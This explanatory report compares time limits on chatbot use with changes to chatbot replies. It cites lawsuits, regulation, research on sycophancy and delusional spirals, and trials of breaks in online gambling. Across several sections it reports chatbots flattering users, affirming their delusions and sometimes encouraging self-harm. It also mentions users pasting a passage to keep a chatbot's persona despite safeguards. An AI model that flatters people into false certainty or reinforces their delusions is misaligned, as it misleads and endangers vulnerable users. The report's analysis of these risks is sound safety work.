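# Usage limits and model behaviour as two ways to make AI chatbots safer

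## What usage limits and changes to a chatbot's replies are

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has built one called Meta AI into its apps, and on Character.AI people talk with invented characters. CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) that several families have sued Character.AI over teenagers who died by suicide or hurt themselves after using it.

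A company that wants to make its chatbot safer can limit use or change what the chatbot writes. Usage friction is any product feature that makes continued use slower, harder or impossible for a time, regardless of the chatbot's replies. Examples include interrupting people, capping their hours and closing the product at night. Model behaviour change is any change to the content or manner of the replies, which a company can make through training, standing instructions, or a system that detects risk and alters the reply. Lawmakers have taken up both tools, for example in California's Adam's Law.

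### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a statistical system that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. When a user sends a message, the software gives the model as much of the conversation as fits, together with standing instructions that the company wrote and the user normally never sees. The model then adds one word or piece of a word at a time until the reply is complete. Every earlier turn that still fits is therefore an input to the next reply, including bad ones. If a user has spent two hours building up a delusion and the chatbot's replies have affirmed it, the model continues from that text. Conversation drift is the gradual worsening of replies as a conversation grows longer.

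A session is one continuous period of use. It can include several chats, and a single chat can continue across sessions for weeks. A user who reaches a time limit at ten in the evening can usually reopen the same chat in the morning. The user has rested by then, but the model is still working from the same text.

Stored memory carries information from one chat to the next. The software keeps notes from earlier chats and adds them to the text the model receives in a new one.

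A companion chatbot is one that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which is possible partly because it has memory. Character.AI is the clearest example. *Character.AI*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes a service where users design a character with its own face and voice, or pick one that somebody else has made, and talk with it by text, voice message or call. The company's slogan is "AI that feels alive". In California law, the category can also include general assistants.

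Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A model that learns from users' immediate approval can learn to flatter, because people tend to like agreement. In the spring of 2025, an update made ChatGPT what OpenAI called "too agreeable", and the company withdrew it. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment.

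### Forms of usage friction

The weakest form of friction is a break reminder, a notice suggesting a pause, which the user can dismiss. A soft limit sets a stopping point, but the user can lift it themselves. A session cap limits the length of one continuous period of use, and a daily cap limits total use in a day across all sessions. A cooldown is a period after a session during which the user cannot resume. Without one, a user who reaches a session cap and doesn't want to stop can start a new session immediately. A time-of-day limit blocks use during set hours, usually at night. A daily cap alone doesn't prevent late-night use, since a teenager with a two-hour allowance can spend all of it between one and three in the morning.

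That ranking is rough, because a usage limit's effect depends as much on its settings as on its form. The settings are what triggers the limit, how long it lasts, who can lift it, and how much of the product it covers. For example, a block from four to five in the morning is nominally stronger than a reminder but will affect almost nobody.

A usage limit can be triggered by minutes in a session, minutes in a day, the time of day, the number of messages, or something in the conversation. Small differences in the trigger change which users reach the limit. The reminder that OpenAI introduced for teenagers in 2026 appears after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). A ten-minute break therefore need not restart the count.

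A usage limit can last anywhere from the second it takes to close a pop-up to the rest of the day or longer. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered a limit of 90 hours a month on the Meta accounts of under-18s, as PPC Land reported in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). That averages three hours a day, but a monthly limit allows much longer use on some days.

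A hard limit is one that the user it applies to cannot lift, even if a parent can, while a soft limit is one the user can lift. Facebook has both kinds. According to Meta's Family Center page for Facebook and Messenger, Facebook reminds teenagers to close it after an hour each day, and parents who supervise an account can set a daily limit after which the teenager cannot get in.

A usage limit can apply to one chat, one account, or all of a company's products. A cap on the length of a single chat would directly affect conversation drift but do almost nothing about total hours, since users can easily start a new chat. An account-wide daily cap reduces total hours but doesn't address drift within a chat.

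Message quotas are also usage limits, although their purpose is to control costs. Chatbot companies commonly cap how many messages a subscriber can send in a given number of hours, because every reply uses computing power. A user who reaches the cap has to wait out a cooldown or pay for a bigger plan. The heaviest users reach it most often.

### Forms of model behaviour change

Training is the most fundamental way to change a chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) divides it into pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from data, and post-training, in which it learns to turn those patterns into helpful answers. Most safety work on tone and content happens in post-training. Developers decide what a good reply looks like, score the model's attempts against that standard, and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Over 90 physicians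 in more than 30 countries helped OpenAI write scoring guides for multi-turn conversations with people in distress. Training changes replies for every user of the model at once, but it only makes unwanted replies less likely, so they can still occur.

Standing instructions are quicker to change. A company can add a line telling the model not to engage in romantic role-play with a minor, and it will affect the next reply without any retraining. But the instruction can have less influence in a long conversation, because it is only one passage in the text that the model responds to, and the rest may include hundreds of turns that encourage the role-play.

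Routing sends a risky conversation to a different model. OpenAI's software checks conversations for signs of acute distress and sends the parts that show them to a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, or sometimes to a faster model that the company has prepared for this purpose. The user stays in the same chat window.

A company can also let the chatbot end a conversation. ChatGPT now does so over serious concerns about violence or harm to others, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page current in December 2026. The page also lists a separate response to the same concerns, a temporary suspension of the account. Ending a chat is the last thing a chatbot can do within a conversation, so it is a borderline case of model behaviour change. A suspension is friction because it shuts the person out of the product.

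### Cases near the boundary

When it is unclear how to classify a feature, one test is whether it would work exactly the same with a different model. If it would, the feature is friction.

Suppose a chatbot writes, in the middle of a conversation about a breakup, that it is getting late and the user might do better to sleep on it. A pop-up could serve the same purpose, but this suggestion is a model behaviour change because it comes from the model. Like other such changes, it can fit the subject and the moment. However, the user can tell the model to stop bringing it up, and a model whose replies have drifted may never make the suggestion at all, whereas a pop-up would appear in both cases.

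Switching memory off by default is harder to classify. It belongs with changes to model behaviour because the replies change when the model no longer receives notes about the user's life. However, it works by removing an input, which the usual list of methods (training, instructions, risk detection) leaves out. It isn't friction, since it neither blocks nor slows use, but it may shorten use indirectly if people find a chatbot that doesn't remember them a poorer companion. In ChatGPT, memory is mostly on by default where it is available, and a parent with a linked account can turn it off.

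A cap triggered by detected distress is friction, because it would lock the user out whichever model was running. It differs from an ordinary time cap only in its trigger, which is less reliable than a clock because it will miss some people in distress and stop others who are fine. It would also shut the product at the moment when someone may be asking for help. OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 post that it wants ChatGPT to be there for people who are struggling, and routing the conversation to another model fits that aim far better than a lockout does. The same detector can trigger either measure, so "the system responds to distress" doesn't specify what happens to the user. A trial of ordinary time caps would provide little evidence about distress-triggered caps, which affect different people at a different moment.

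ChatGPT's parental settings include both a usage limit and a change to the chatbot's replies. Quiet hours are the usage limit, and they block access during a schedule that the parent sets. Study hours also follow a schedule, but they leave access open and start new chats in a mode that guides a student with questions instead of giving the answer.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced its break reminder on 4 August 2025. During a long session, a small window appears with the words "Just checking in" and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Users have to click or tap through it to continue, as Engadget reported in *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*. OpenAI's published sample has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which offers a way out of the chat. The company did not specify how long a session must be to trigger the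 reminder and said it would keep adjusting when it appears. In the same post, it wrote that it does not judge success by time spent, though it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A reminder that ends a session would not hurt that measure of return visits if the user came back the next day.

OpenAI introduced quiet hours in September 2025 with its first parental controls, which *Introducing parental controls* presented as optional settings for families. Quiet hours are still optional and, according to the current help page, off by default, with no hours scheduled. A parent can set several blocks of time, and the teenager cannot change them while the accounts are linked. But either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent then gets a notification and loses control of the settings. Quiet hours are therefore a hard limit only while the teenager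 keeps the accounts linked, and the parent can depend on being notified but not on the limit itself.

Break reminders for teenagers followed in the summer of 2026, as *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported on 16 July. A month later, OpenAI combined them with its other protections in a separate version of ChatGPT. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026), the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI wants this version to avoid romantic talk, not to make teenagers emotionally dependent on it, and not to suggest that it is conscious or can feel. Teenagers get these changes to replies and the dismissible break reminders by default, but their access is blocked only if they or a parent arrange it.

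### Character.AI

Character.AI went much further when it announced on 29 October 2025 that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then they could chat for a limited time each day, starting at two hours and shrinking over the following weeks, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company also announced a new age-assurance system, which establishes or estimates whether a user is a child. The two-hour cap, often cited as an example of a daily limit on a companion chatbot, was a temporary step towards a ban and lasted less than four weeks. Teenagers kept the features that involve no conversation, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

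The closure removed one feature for one age group. It does not fit the definition of friction very well, because friction makes use impossible for a time and the closure had no end date. It also did not change the chatbot's replies.

The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users that the platform was still running, that it expected to complete a sale by the end of November or perhaps early December, and that it would wind the platform down if it received no suitable bid.

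### Meta

Meta developed its time limits for social media, and they came to cover chatbots almost incidentally. In October 2025 Mosseri and Wang (2025) pointed out in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents could already limit a teenager's use of an app to as little as 15 minutes a day, and that time spent talking to AIs counted towards the total. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. According to its help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, from later in 2026, teenagers could still use only the Meta AI assistant. The page lists Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, but not the separate Meta AI app, as apps on which parents can limit time and schedule breaks. The Meta AI app gained parental supervision in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to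 Meta AI app*, describes a view of the past week's topics and a stricter content setting, which controls replies.

A court settlement will bring a much larger change. On 26 August 2026 a federal judge approved an agreement between Meta and more than fifty attorneys general of American states and territories. According to Meta (2026), under-18s will by default have a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and will be blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction, so for the teenager both are hard limits. PPC Land, working from the court documents, adds that the count restarts at midnight, that a teenager's accounts share one allowance, and that a parent who loosens the limit must choose whether the change lasts a day, a week, 30 days or until further notice.

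The agreement also provides for interruptions after every 15 minutes of continuous use and at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use. Meta calls these prompts, while the Alabama Attorney General's Office calls them mandatory pauses in *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). According to PPC Land, the documents require a conspicuous notice at 15 minutes and "productive pauses" at 60 and 90, which must grow longer or more prominent. Whether these are reminders or short cooldowns will depend on how Meta builds them. The interruptions are due in late December 2026, and the daily limit and night block are due by late February 2027.

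The agreement's limits may not apply to chatbots. The agreement is about scrolling, and it exempts direct messages from both the daily limit and the night block. Meta's announcement leaves it unclear whether a conversation with Meta AI, which looks and works much like a direct message, counts as messaging. If it does, a teenager who has used up two hours of Instagram could keep talking to the chatbot, unless a parent has set one of the older app limits, which count that time.

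## Which harms depend on time spent and which on a single reply

The two-hour limit that Meta has agreed to will shorten teenagers' use without changing what they see during those two hours. A similar limit on a chatbot could reduce harms that depend on time spent, such as lost sleep, which can occur even when every reply is sensible. It would not stop the chatbot from giving someone in crisis a dangerous answer in the first minute.

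### Harm from a single reply

Some harms can come from a single bad reply, however short the conversation. A chatbot might give a dangerous answer to a person who is thinking about suicide, or practical help to a person planning a crime. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on children's chatbots, quotes a letter from 42 state attorneys general. They had collected parents' reports of chatbots encouraging drug use, violence and secrecy, and wrote that even "a single AI interaction" with a child on such subjects would be troubling.

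A time limit reduces this kind of harm only by leaving fewer occasions for it. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* describes research from January 2026 on how chatbots respond to users with symptoms of mental illness. The chatbots failed 88% of the time, with assurances such as "you are definitely fine", and took about nine turns to fail (a turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply). At a message a minute, nine turns take about nine minutes, and the shortest daily limit Meta offers parents is 15 minutes.

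People who set out to misuse a chatbot can also ask the dangerous question first, so a message quota restrains only misuse that needs many messages. It would hinder a fraudster who wants ten thousand individually written emails, but not somebody who wants one answer. The committee's list of cases includes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent six months planning a school stabbing, partly with ChatGPT, and the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University, who exchanged over 200 messages with it. A heavy user can send that many in a day. Only a change to the replies would have made much difference to what either of them could get from ChatGPT.

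### Harm that builds up with use

Cumulative harm grows with total time or frequency of use. Lost sleep is the simplest example, though it depends on the time of day as well. People may also become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, see less of their friends, or lose skills they no longer practise.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Some users asked it to write their romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more in a conversation, sent the text almost unchanged and came straight back for the next one. Any one of those replies might be harmless. The study focuses on the loss of skills people need to see their situation accurately and act on their own values. It does not count every lost skill as a harm, since somebody with GPS can do without navigating by the stars. It argues that small distortions can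 compound, because people who act on a distorted belief end up in circumstances that reflect it. The researchers could not measure this because, for privacy reasons, they looked at single transcripts rather than following users over months.

Usage limits work best against harm that builds up over time. A night-time block gives a teenager the chance to sleep regardless of which model is running. But the harm per hour can also depend on the replies. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with a neutral one and found the effect its title describes. An hour with a flattering chatbot may harm a person's friendships more than an hour with one that sometimes disagrees.

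### Harm from conversation drift

Drift produces a third class of harm. The best-known example is a delusion that a chatbot reinforces over many hours. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a common pattern in which harmless use gradually turns into delusion. This happens partly because models get worse at finding and connecting the relevant parts of a text, including their safety instructions, as the text gets longer. Researchers call this context rot, and researchers at Anthropic have measured it in current models.

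*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Half of their 4,761 chats had 14 messages or fewer, so the shorter half must have held less than a tenth of all the messages. Nearly all of these people's exposure therefore came in the longer chats, where a limit on chat length would at least have applied.

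Whether it would have helped depends on what carries over to the next chat. Participants devised rituals and coded messages to bring "their" chatbot back in a new session. One asked the chatbot for a passage that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, and pasted it into chat after chat. Drift can also carry over without any effort by the user, through stored memory or through compaction, in which the software summarises the older part of a long chat. *TherapyProbe* (2026), which tested mental health chatbots on simulated users, describes a related problem called crisis fatigue, in which a chatbot treats a user's distress as routine after the user has mentioned it in several sessions. The proposed remedy is a risk score that adds up warning signs across sessions.

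### Counting harmful replies

A simple formula helps to compare the two measures. Let p₁ be the chance that the reply at the first turn is harmful, p₂ the chance at the second, and so on. The expected number of harmful replies in a day of n turns is the sum of these chances:

E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The expected number of bad replies is the sum of the chances of a bad reply at each turn. Usage limits reduce the number of turns, while changes to model behaviour reduce the chance at each turn. The sum is correct even if one bad reply makes another more likely, provided the chance at each turn is averaged over everything that might have happened earlier in the conversation.

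In this example, which uses invented figures, a user sends 240 messages over four hours each day. If each message carries a constant 1 in 10,000 risk of a harmful reply, E, the expected number of harmful replies a day, is 240 × 0.0001 = 0.024, or about one every six weeks. A two-hour daily cap halves the number of messages and so halves E. If the user spends one of the two lost hours on another app that is equally risky, 180 messages remain and E falls by only 25%. With no cap, a model with 80% lower risk per message reduces E to 0.0048.

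To represent drift, suppose instead that the risk is one in a million at the first turn and rises by one in a million with each later turn. E is then (1 + 2 + … + 240) ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.029. Most of the risk now comes late in the day, so dividing the day into shorter pieces has a much larger effect.

| Invented scenario | Turns | E per day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant risk** | | | |
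| No measure | 240 | 0.0240 | – |
| Two-hour cap, half the lost time moved to an equally risky app | 180 | 0.0180 | 25% |
| Two-hour cap | 120 | 0.0120 | 50% |
| Model 80% safer | 240 | 0.0048 | 80% |
| Two-hour cap and safer model | 120 | 0.0024 | 90% |
| **Risk rising with each turn** | | | |
| No measure | 240 | 0.0289 | – |
| Two 60-turn sessions, the second continuing the first | 120 | 0.0073 | 75% |
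| Four 60-turn sessions, each starting afresh | 240 | 0.0073 | 75% |
| Model 80% safer | 240 | 0.0058 | 80% |
| Two 60-turn sessions, each starting afresh | 120 | 0.0037 | 87% |

If risk rises as a chat gets longer, four separate one-hour chats protect the user as well as a two-hour cap on a chat that resumes where it stopped, without reducing the time the user can spend chatting. A cap protects the user better than a safer model does if each session starts a new chat, but less well if the old chat resumes.

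Nobody has published the actual chance of harm per turn. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but that rate is per conversation and counts potential rather than actual harm. The formula also gives the same weight to a clumsy reassurance and a lethal instruction, and it leaves out lost sleep.

### The feedback loop between user and chatbot

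Starting a new chat clears the earlier text but leaves the user's beliefs unchanged. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that the chatbot's faults alone cannot explain the danger, because it arises from the interaction between the chatbot and the user.

In the loop they describe, a user voices a suspicion, perhaps that colleagues are leaving them out, and a sycophantic chatbot tends to validate it. The reply is fluent and confident, so the user takes it as outside confirmation and states the suspicion more firmly. That statement becomes part of the text the model responds to, so its next reply is firmer too. They call this bidirectional belief amplification, using "belief" for the chatbot only as shorthand for the role it is playing. Isolated people are at particular risk because they have nobody else to disagree with them.

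The authors tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot, in one of six styles from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy scored the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message (regression coefficient 0.37), and the user's paranoia also predicted the chatbot's (0.45). Both effects were highly statistically significant.

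This is evidence about GPT-4o-mini more than about people. No human took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to feed the paranoia. They also call many aspects of their proposal speculative. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the name as well, because in a classic *folie à deux* a psychotic person passes a delusion to somebody close to them, and a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. That is a fair objection to the label, but it doesn't count against the loop itself.

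If the loop between user and chatbot is real, a forced break interrupts the chatbot's side only if the conversation text is cleared, and the user's side only if something happens during the break, such as sleep or a talk with a sceptical friend. Isolated users, who are the paper's main concern, may spend an hour's break just waiting.

### Why agreement raises certainty

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that an agreeable chatbot can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly. The paper's ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising confidence in light of evidence.

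The person starts with some evidence, d₀, and has confidence p(h | d₀) in each possible hypothesis h. They choose one hypothesis, with probability equal to their confidence in it, and tell the chatbot which one. An unbiased chatbot ignores their choice and gives an example from the world as it is. After enough of these examples, the person's confidence moves to the hypothesis that fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot picks an example d that the person's hypothesis predicts, and the person mistakes it for independent evidence.

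Let q(d) be the chance of seeing example d, given everything the person currently believes. By Bayes' rule, their confidence in h after seeing d is p(d | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ q(d). The chatbot chose its example using a hypothesis drawn from those same beliefs, so the actual chance of seeing d is also q(d). The person's average confidence afterwards is the sum, over all possible examples, of their confidence after each one times its chance q(d). The two q(d) terms cancel, leaving p(h | d₀), the confidence they started with, so on average the conversation teaches them nothing about h.

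Individual experiences differ from the average, however. Someone who names a hypothesis and keeps getting examples that fit it becomes more and more sure of it. If thirty out of a hundred people begin by naming the right answer, then after a long talk with this chatbot, about thirty will be certain of the right answer and about seventy will be just as certain of a wrong one.

Batista and Griffiths then ran an experiment with 557 people. Each saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the rule behind them, with a chatbot supplying a new sequence each time. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". When the sequences were random examples of the rule, 29.5% of people found it, and the group's confidence fell by 57 points out of 100. With ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about which sequences to choose,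 only 5.9% found it, yet that group's confidence rose by about 5 points.

The guessing game took the median participant 5.4 minutes, so no session cap would have prevented the effect, though the researchers acknowledge that a game with nothing at stake is very different from a delusion. The chatbot they told to be enthusiastic and validating did no worse than the ordinary one, at 11.8%. The problem seems to come more from which evidence the chatbot offers than from its tone, so a company that only made its model less effusive could leave most of the problem in place.

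Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, extended this kind of analysis to conversations of 100 rounds. They simulated a user who reasons ideally and starts undecided between a true and a false claim, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false one. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always told the user what would please them, true or not. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose the truths that suited the user. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped only partly.

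In the simulation, such a spiral can also be fast. With the settings used, each confirming reply multiplies the odds in favour of the false claim by 1.5. Twelve in a row take an undecided person past 99% confidence in it. The settings are arbitrary, so twelve is not a forecast for real people, but the mechanism does not require a long session.

### The case that limits suffice

The argument for relying on usage limits has four premises:

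1. A chatbot can harm its user only while they are using it.
2. Serious harm falls mainly on the heaviest users, in long chats and late at night.
3. A hard limit takes away heavy use whatever the model writes, so it works even against failures that nobody has foreseen.
4. The use that remains is safe enough.

The third premise is attractive because developers cannot try out every possible conversation. Dohnány and colleagues point out that safety tests tend to use short, scripted chats, while real ones can last for days. A timer requires no such testing, but it only works if users don't move to another app.

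The argument fails at the fourth premise. A dangerous reply or false certainty can come within minutes. The committee's list of deaths includes a 23-year-old who had been talking to ChatGPT for four hours, and a two-hour cap might have cut that conversation short. It also includes teenagers whose families describe months of use, which a cap would reduce but not end. A shorter cap makes the fourth premise more plausible, but the first premise then supports a ban just as well as a limit. It also increases the burden on everybody else. TechNet, an industry association that opposed fixed limits in the California bill, gave the example of a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork.

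### The case that better replies suffice

The opposite argument also has four premises:

1. A chatbot affects people through what it writes.
2. Developers can identify harmful kinds of reply and train the model not to produce them, or detect a user at risk and respond differently.
3. These improvements hold up in long chats and with unusual users.
4. Time spent with a chatbot that replies well does no harm.

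An opinion article in Undark (2025) argues that when a user shows signs of self-harm, despair or psychosis, a chatbot should stop mirroring delusions and direct the person to human support. Such changes in model behaviour protect people from the first reply without restricting harmless use.

A teenager who chats for four hours from midnight loses the same amount of sleep whether the replies are good or bad. That alone makes the fourth premise false, and no amount of training will prevent the lost sleep. The chatbot can suggest going to bed, but the teenager can keep typing, and better replies might even make staying up more appealing.

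The third premise is also doubtful. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that was sycophantic in only one reply out of ten produced measurably more delusion than an impartial one. The remaining harmful replies also add up across many users. If a million people used a chatbot like the user in the invented example, the 80% safer model would still produce 4,800 harmful replies a day in total.

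In the simulations, however, an impartial chatbot nearly eliminated the spirals, so the results are not evidence against changing replies in general. Factual accuracy and warnings were the measures that fell short. Some evidence about sycophancy in general is more reassuring. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary, measurably sycophantic model improved people's accuracy on average on questions with a right answer, though it notes that the results could differ for matters of identity and politics.

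### When the replies affect the hours

The number of turns and the risk per turn are separate quantities in the formula, but flattery may increase both. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. When the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and a user who is already attached may both stay longer and prompt such messages. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices, which gives a company a commercial reason not to prevent them.

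If flattery does lengthen use, making the replies less flattering also works as a soft usage limit. Suppose the 80% safer model in the example is also less flattering, and the user loses interest after 180 messages. E falls to 0.0036, and the user spends an hour less on the chatbot without any timer. Flattery could also undermine a cap. If a company combined a two-hour limit with a flattering model, its users would reach the limit wanting more, which is when people look for another app.

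### When a limit cuts off a person in crisis

The formula counts the harmful replies that a cap prevents but not the helpful ones. If a person in crisis reaches the end of their two hours, the cap might block a reply that would have given them a crisis line's number. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) warns that when a chatbot abruptly refuses to go on, people in severe distress may feel rejected and be left without support. Although the paper is about refusals rather than usage limits, a lockout screen would end the conversation just as suddenly. An ordinary timer makes no exception for users who might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, whereas Anthropic has instructed the Claude models that can end abusive conversations not to do so in those cases.

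How much a person loses by being cut off depends on what the chatbot would have written. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Those users came forward because a chatbot had harmed them, so the figures are probably worse than average. Still, a cap that ended such conversations would have prevented some of the worst replies along with a larger number of helpful ones.

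An interruption also does little good by itself. In one test in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a simulated user described suicidal plans to a companion chatbot. A content filter interrupted the conversation at turn 18, but it resumed at turn 19, and the user never received a crisis resource.

### Substitutes or complements

Two measures are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. For single-reply harm, usage limits and safer model behaviour are partial substitutes. In the constant-risk example, the two-hour cap prevents 0.012 harmful replies a day with the original model but only 0.0024 with the safer one. The cap still halves the risk, but the risk is already so small that many people would rather keep the two hours of use it takes away. This reason for a cap therefore weakens as a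 company makes its model safer.

That reasoning does not apply to sleep. Even if a model never gave a harmful reply, the case for a night-time block would be just as strong.

The measures complement each other in cases of crisis and drift. A cap is less dangerous to a person in distress if the software can recognise the distress, let the conversation reach a safe end and put the person in touch with somebody. For drift, a session cap can be combined with clearing the chatbot's memory between sessions. Clearing the memory does not help a user who stays in one chat for four hours, because there is no second session. In the example, once a cap divides the evening into two one-hour sessions, clearing the memory halves the remaining risk, from 0.0073 to 0.0037.

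## Gambling trials of breaks and spending limits

Whether a forced break helps depends largely on what people do when it ends. The best evidence on this comes from online gambling, where companies have tried breaks and spending limits on thousands of paying customers and researchers have tracked the results.

### How gambling compares with chatbot use

Gambling sessions, like the heaviest chatbot use, can be long and absorbing. The usual argument for a forced break is that it can end the trance-like state that long, unbroken play produces and give the player a chance to think (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021, *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*). Online customers bet through personal accounts, so researchers can use a complete record of when people played and what they staked instead of relying on memory.

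The harm from gambling is different, though, because it is mostly lost money, which the operator can count exactly. Nobody has a comparable measure for a deepening delusion. Breaks also work differently. In the most common slot games, each spin is independent of the last, so a player who returns after a break faces the same odds as before, whereas a chat that has drifted still has the earlier messages in it when the user reopens it.

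A slot machine therefore resembles the constant-risk example. Jonsson, Carlbring and Lindner (2024), in *Offering an auto-play feature likely increases total gambling activity at online slot-machines*, give 95% as a typical share of stakes that a machine pays back. At that rate:

expected loss = number of spins × average stake × 0.05

This is true in both the first minute and the fourth hour. Gambling trials can show whether a limit gets people to stop, but they provide no evidence about drift in chatbot conversations.

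### The Norwegian trial of longer breaks

The largest experiment took place at Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling operator. Its website already interrupted anyone who gambled for about 60 minutes without stopping, showing a pop-up and blocking play for 90 seconds. Hopfgartner and colleagues tested whether a longer break would keep people away for longer.

The trial covered 21,129 customers who reached at least one break between 17 April and 21 May 2020. The researchers assigned them to groups at random. About 60% kept the existing 90-second break. The rest saw a pop-up with an added logout button, and most of them had a break of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes. Some pop-ups also showed what the customer had bet, won and lost that day. One group had a 90-second break without a countdown, so its members didn't know when they could play again. Customers could not avoid the break by opening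 a second session.

The researchers measured how long people stayed away after the break had ended. They also compared the amount each person bet in the hour after resuming with the amount in the hour before the break. These are the results for the groups without feedback on winnings and losses:

| Break after an hour of play | Median extra time away | Longest-lasting quarter of absences | Median change in amount bet |
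|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, no logout button | 0.5 min | 2.2 min or more | −20.4% |
| 90 seconds | 0.6 min | 3.0 min or more | −19.2% |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 min | 9.1 min or more | −19.1% |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 min | 39.9 min or more | −17.3% |

Most people resumed gambling almost immediately after the break. The typical interruption, including the break itself, lasted two minutes under the old rule and about 21 minutes under the rule with the longest break.

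In the paper's statistical model, a 15-minute break increased extra time away by 809% compared with a 90-second break, and a 5-minute break increased it by 182%. The typical extra time away in the control group was under 40 seconds, so even an 809% increase brings that to only about six minutes. The logout button alone added 24%, or less than ten seconds. Feedback on winnings and losses had no significant effect on time away. Hiding the countdown added 66%, perhaps because players had less reason to watch the screen, though the researchers expected people to learn the length of the break eventually.

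Longer breaks did not change how much people bet afterwards. The amount fell by about a fifth in every group. The researchers attributed this to regression to the mean, since breaks tend to interrupt unusually intense sessions and the next session is likely to be more ordinary whatever happens in between.

A longer break could still have saved people money, because the measure covers only what they bet after resuming, not what they would have bet during the break. But Norsk Tipping also caps online losses at 10,000 kroner a month, about $1,000 at the time. The number of breaks jumped on 1 May, partly because heavy gamblers who had reached the cap in April came back. For them, a break may only have postponed losses that the cap would limit anyway.

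### Who stayed away, and for how long

A second paper on the same trial, *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* by Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), covers March to July 2020, when 23,234 players received at least one break. The researchers analysed the 12,510 who had a break both before and during the trial. They compared each group's change over time with the control group's, which removes seasonal effects.

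They counted players as having stopped for the day if the next bet came on a later date and at least seven hours after the break. Longer breaks made stopping more common, but most players still did not stop. After three-quarters of the 15-minute breaks in the table, the player was betting again within 40 minutes.

The researchers also divided players by how quickly they had resumed before the trial. The hurried half had typically waited about 10 seconds and the unhurried half about 84. A 15-minute break increased the hurried players' extra time away by 1,863%, compared with 966% for the unhurried. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the hurried players to be more eager to get back. But the hurried players had started from a much shorter wait, so they still returned sooner, after about three extra minutes compared with about fifteen for the unhurried.

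Players who clicked the logout button stayed away longest, and more players clicked it when the break was longer. Many of them had presumably already decided to stop, so the button can't account for the whole difference. Still, it is simple to add and makes stopping as easy as waiting out the break. OpenAI's published sample of ChatGPT's break reminder has no equivalent.

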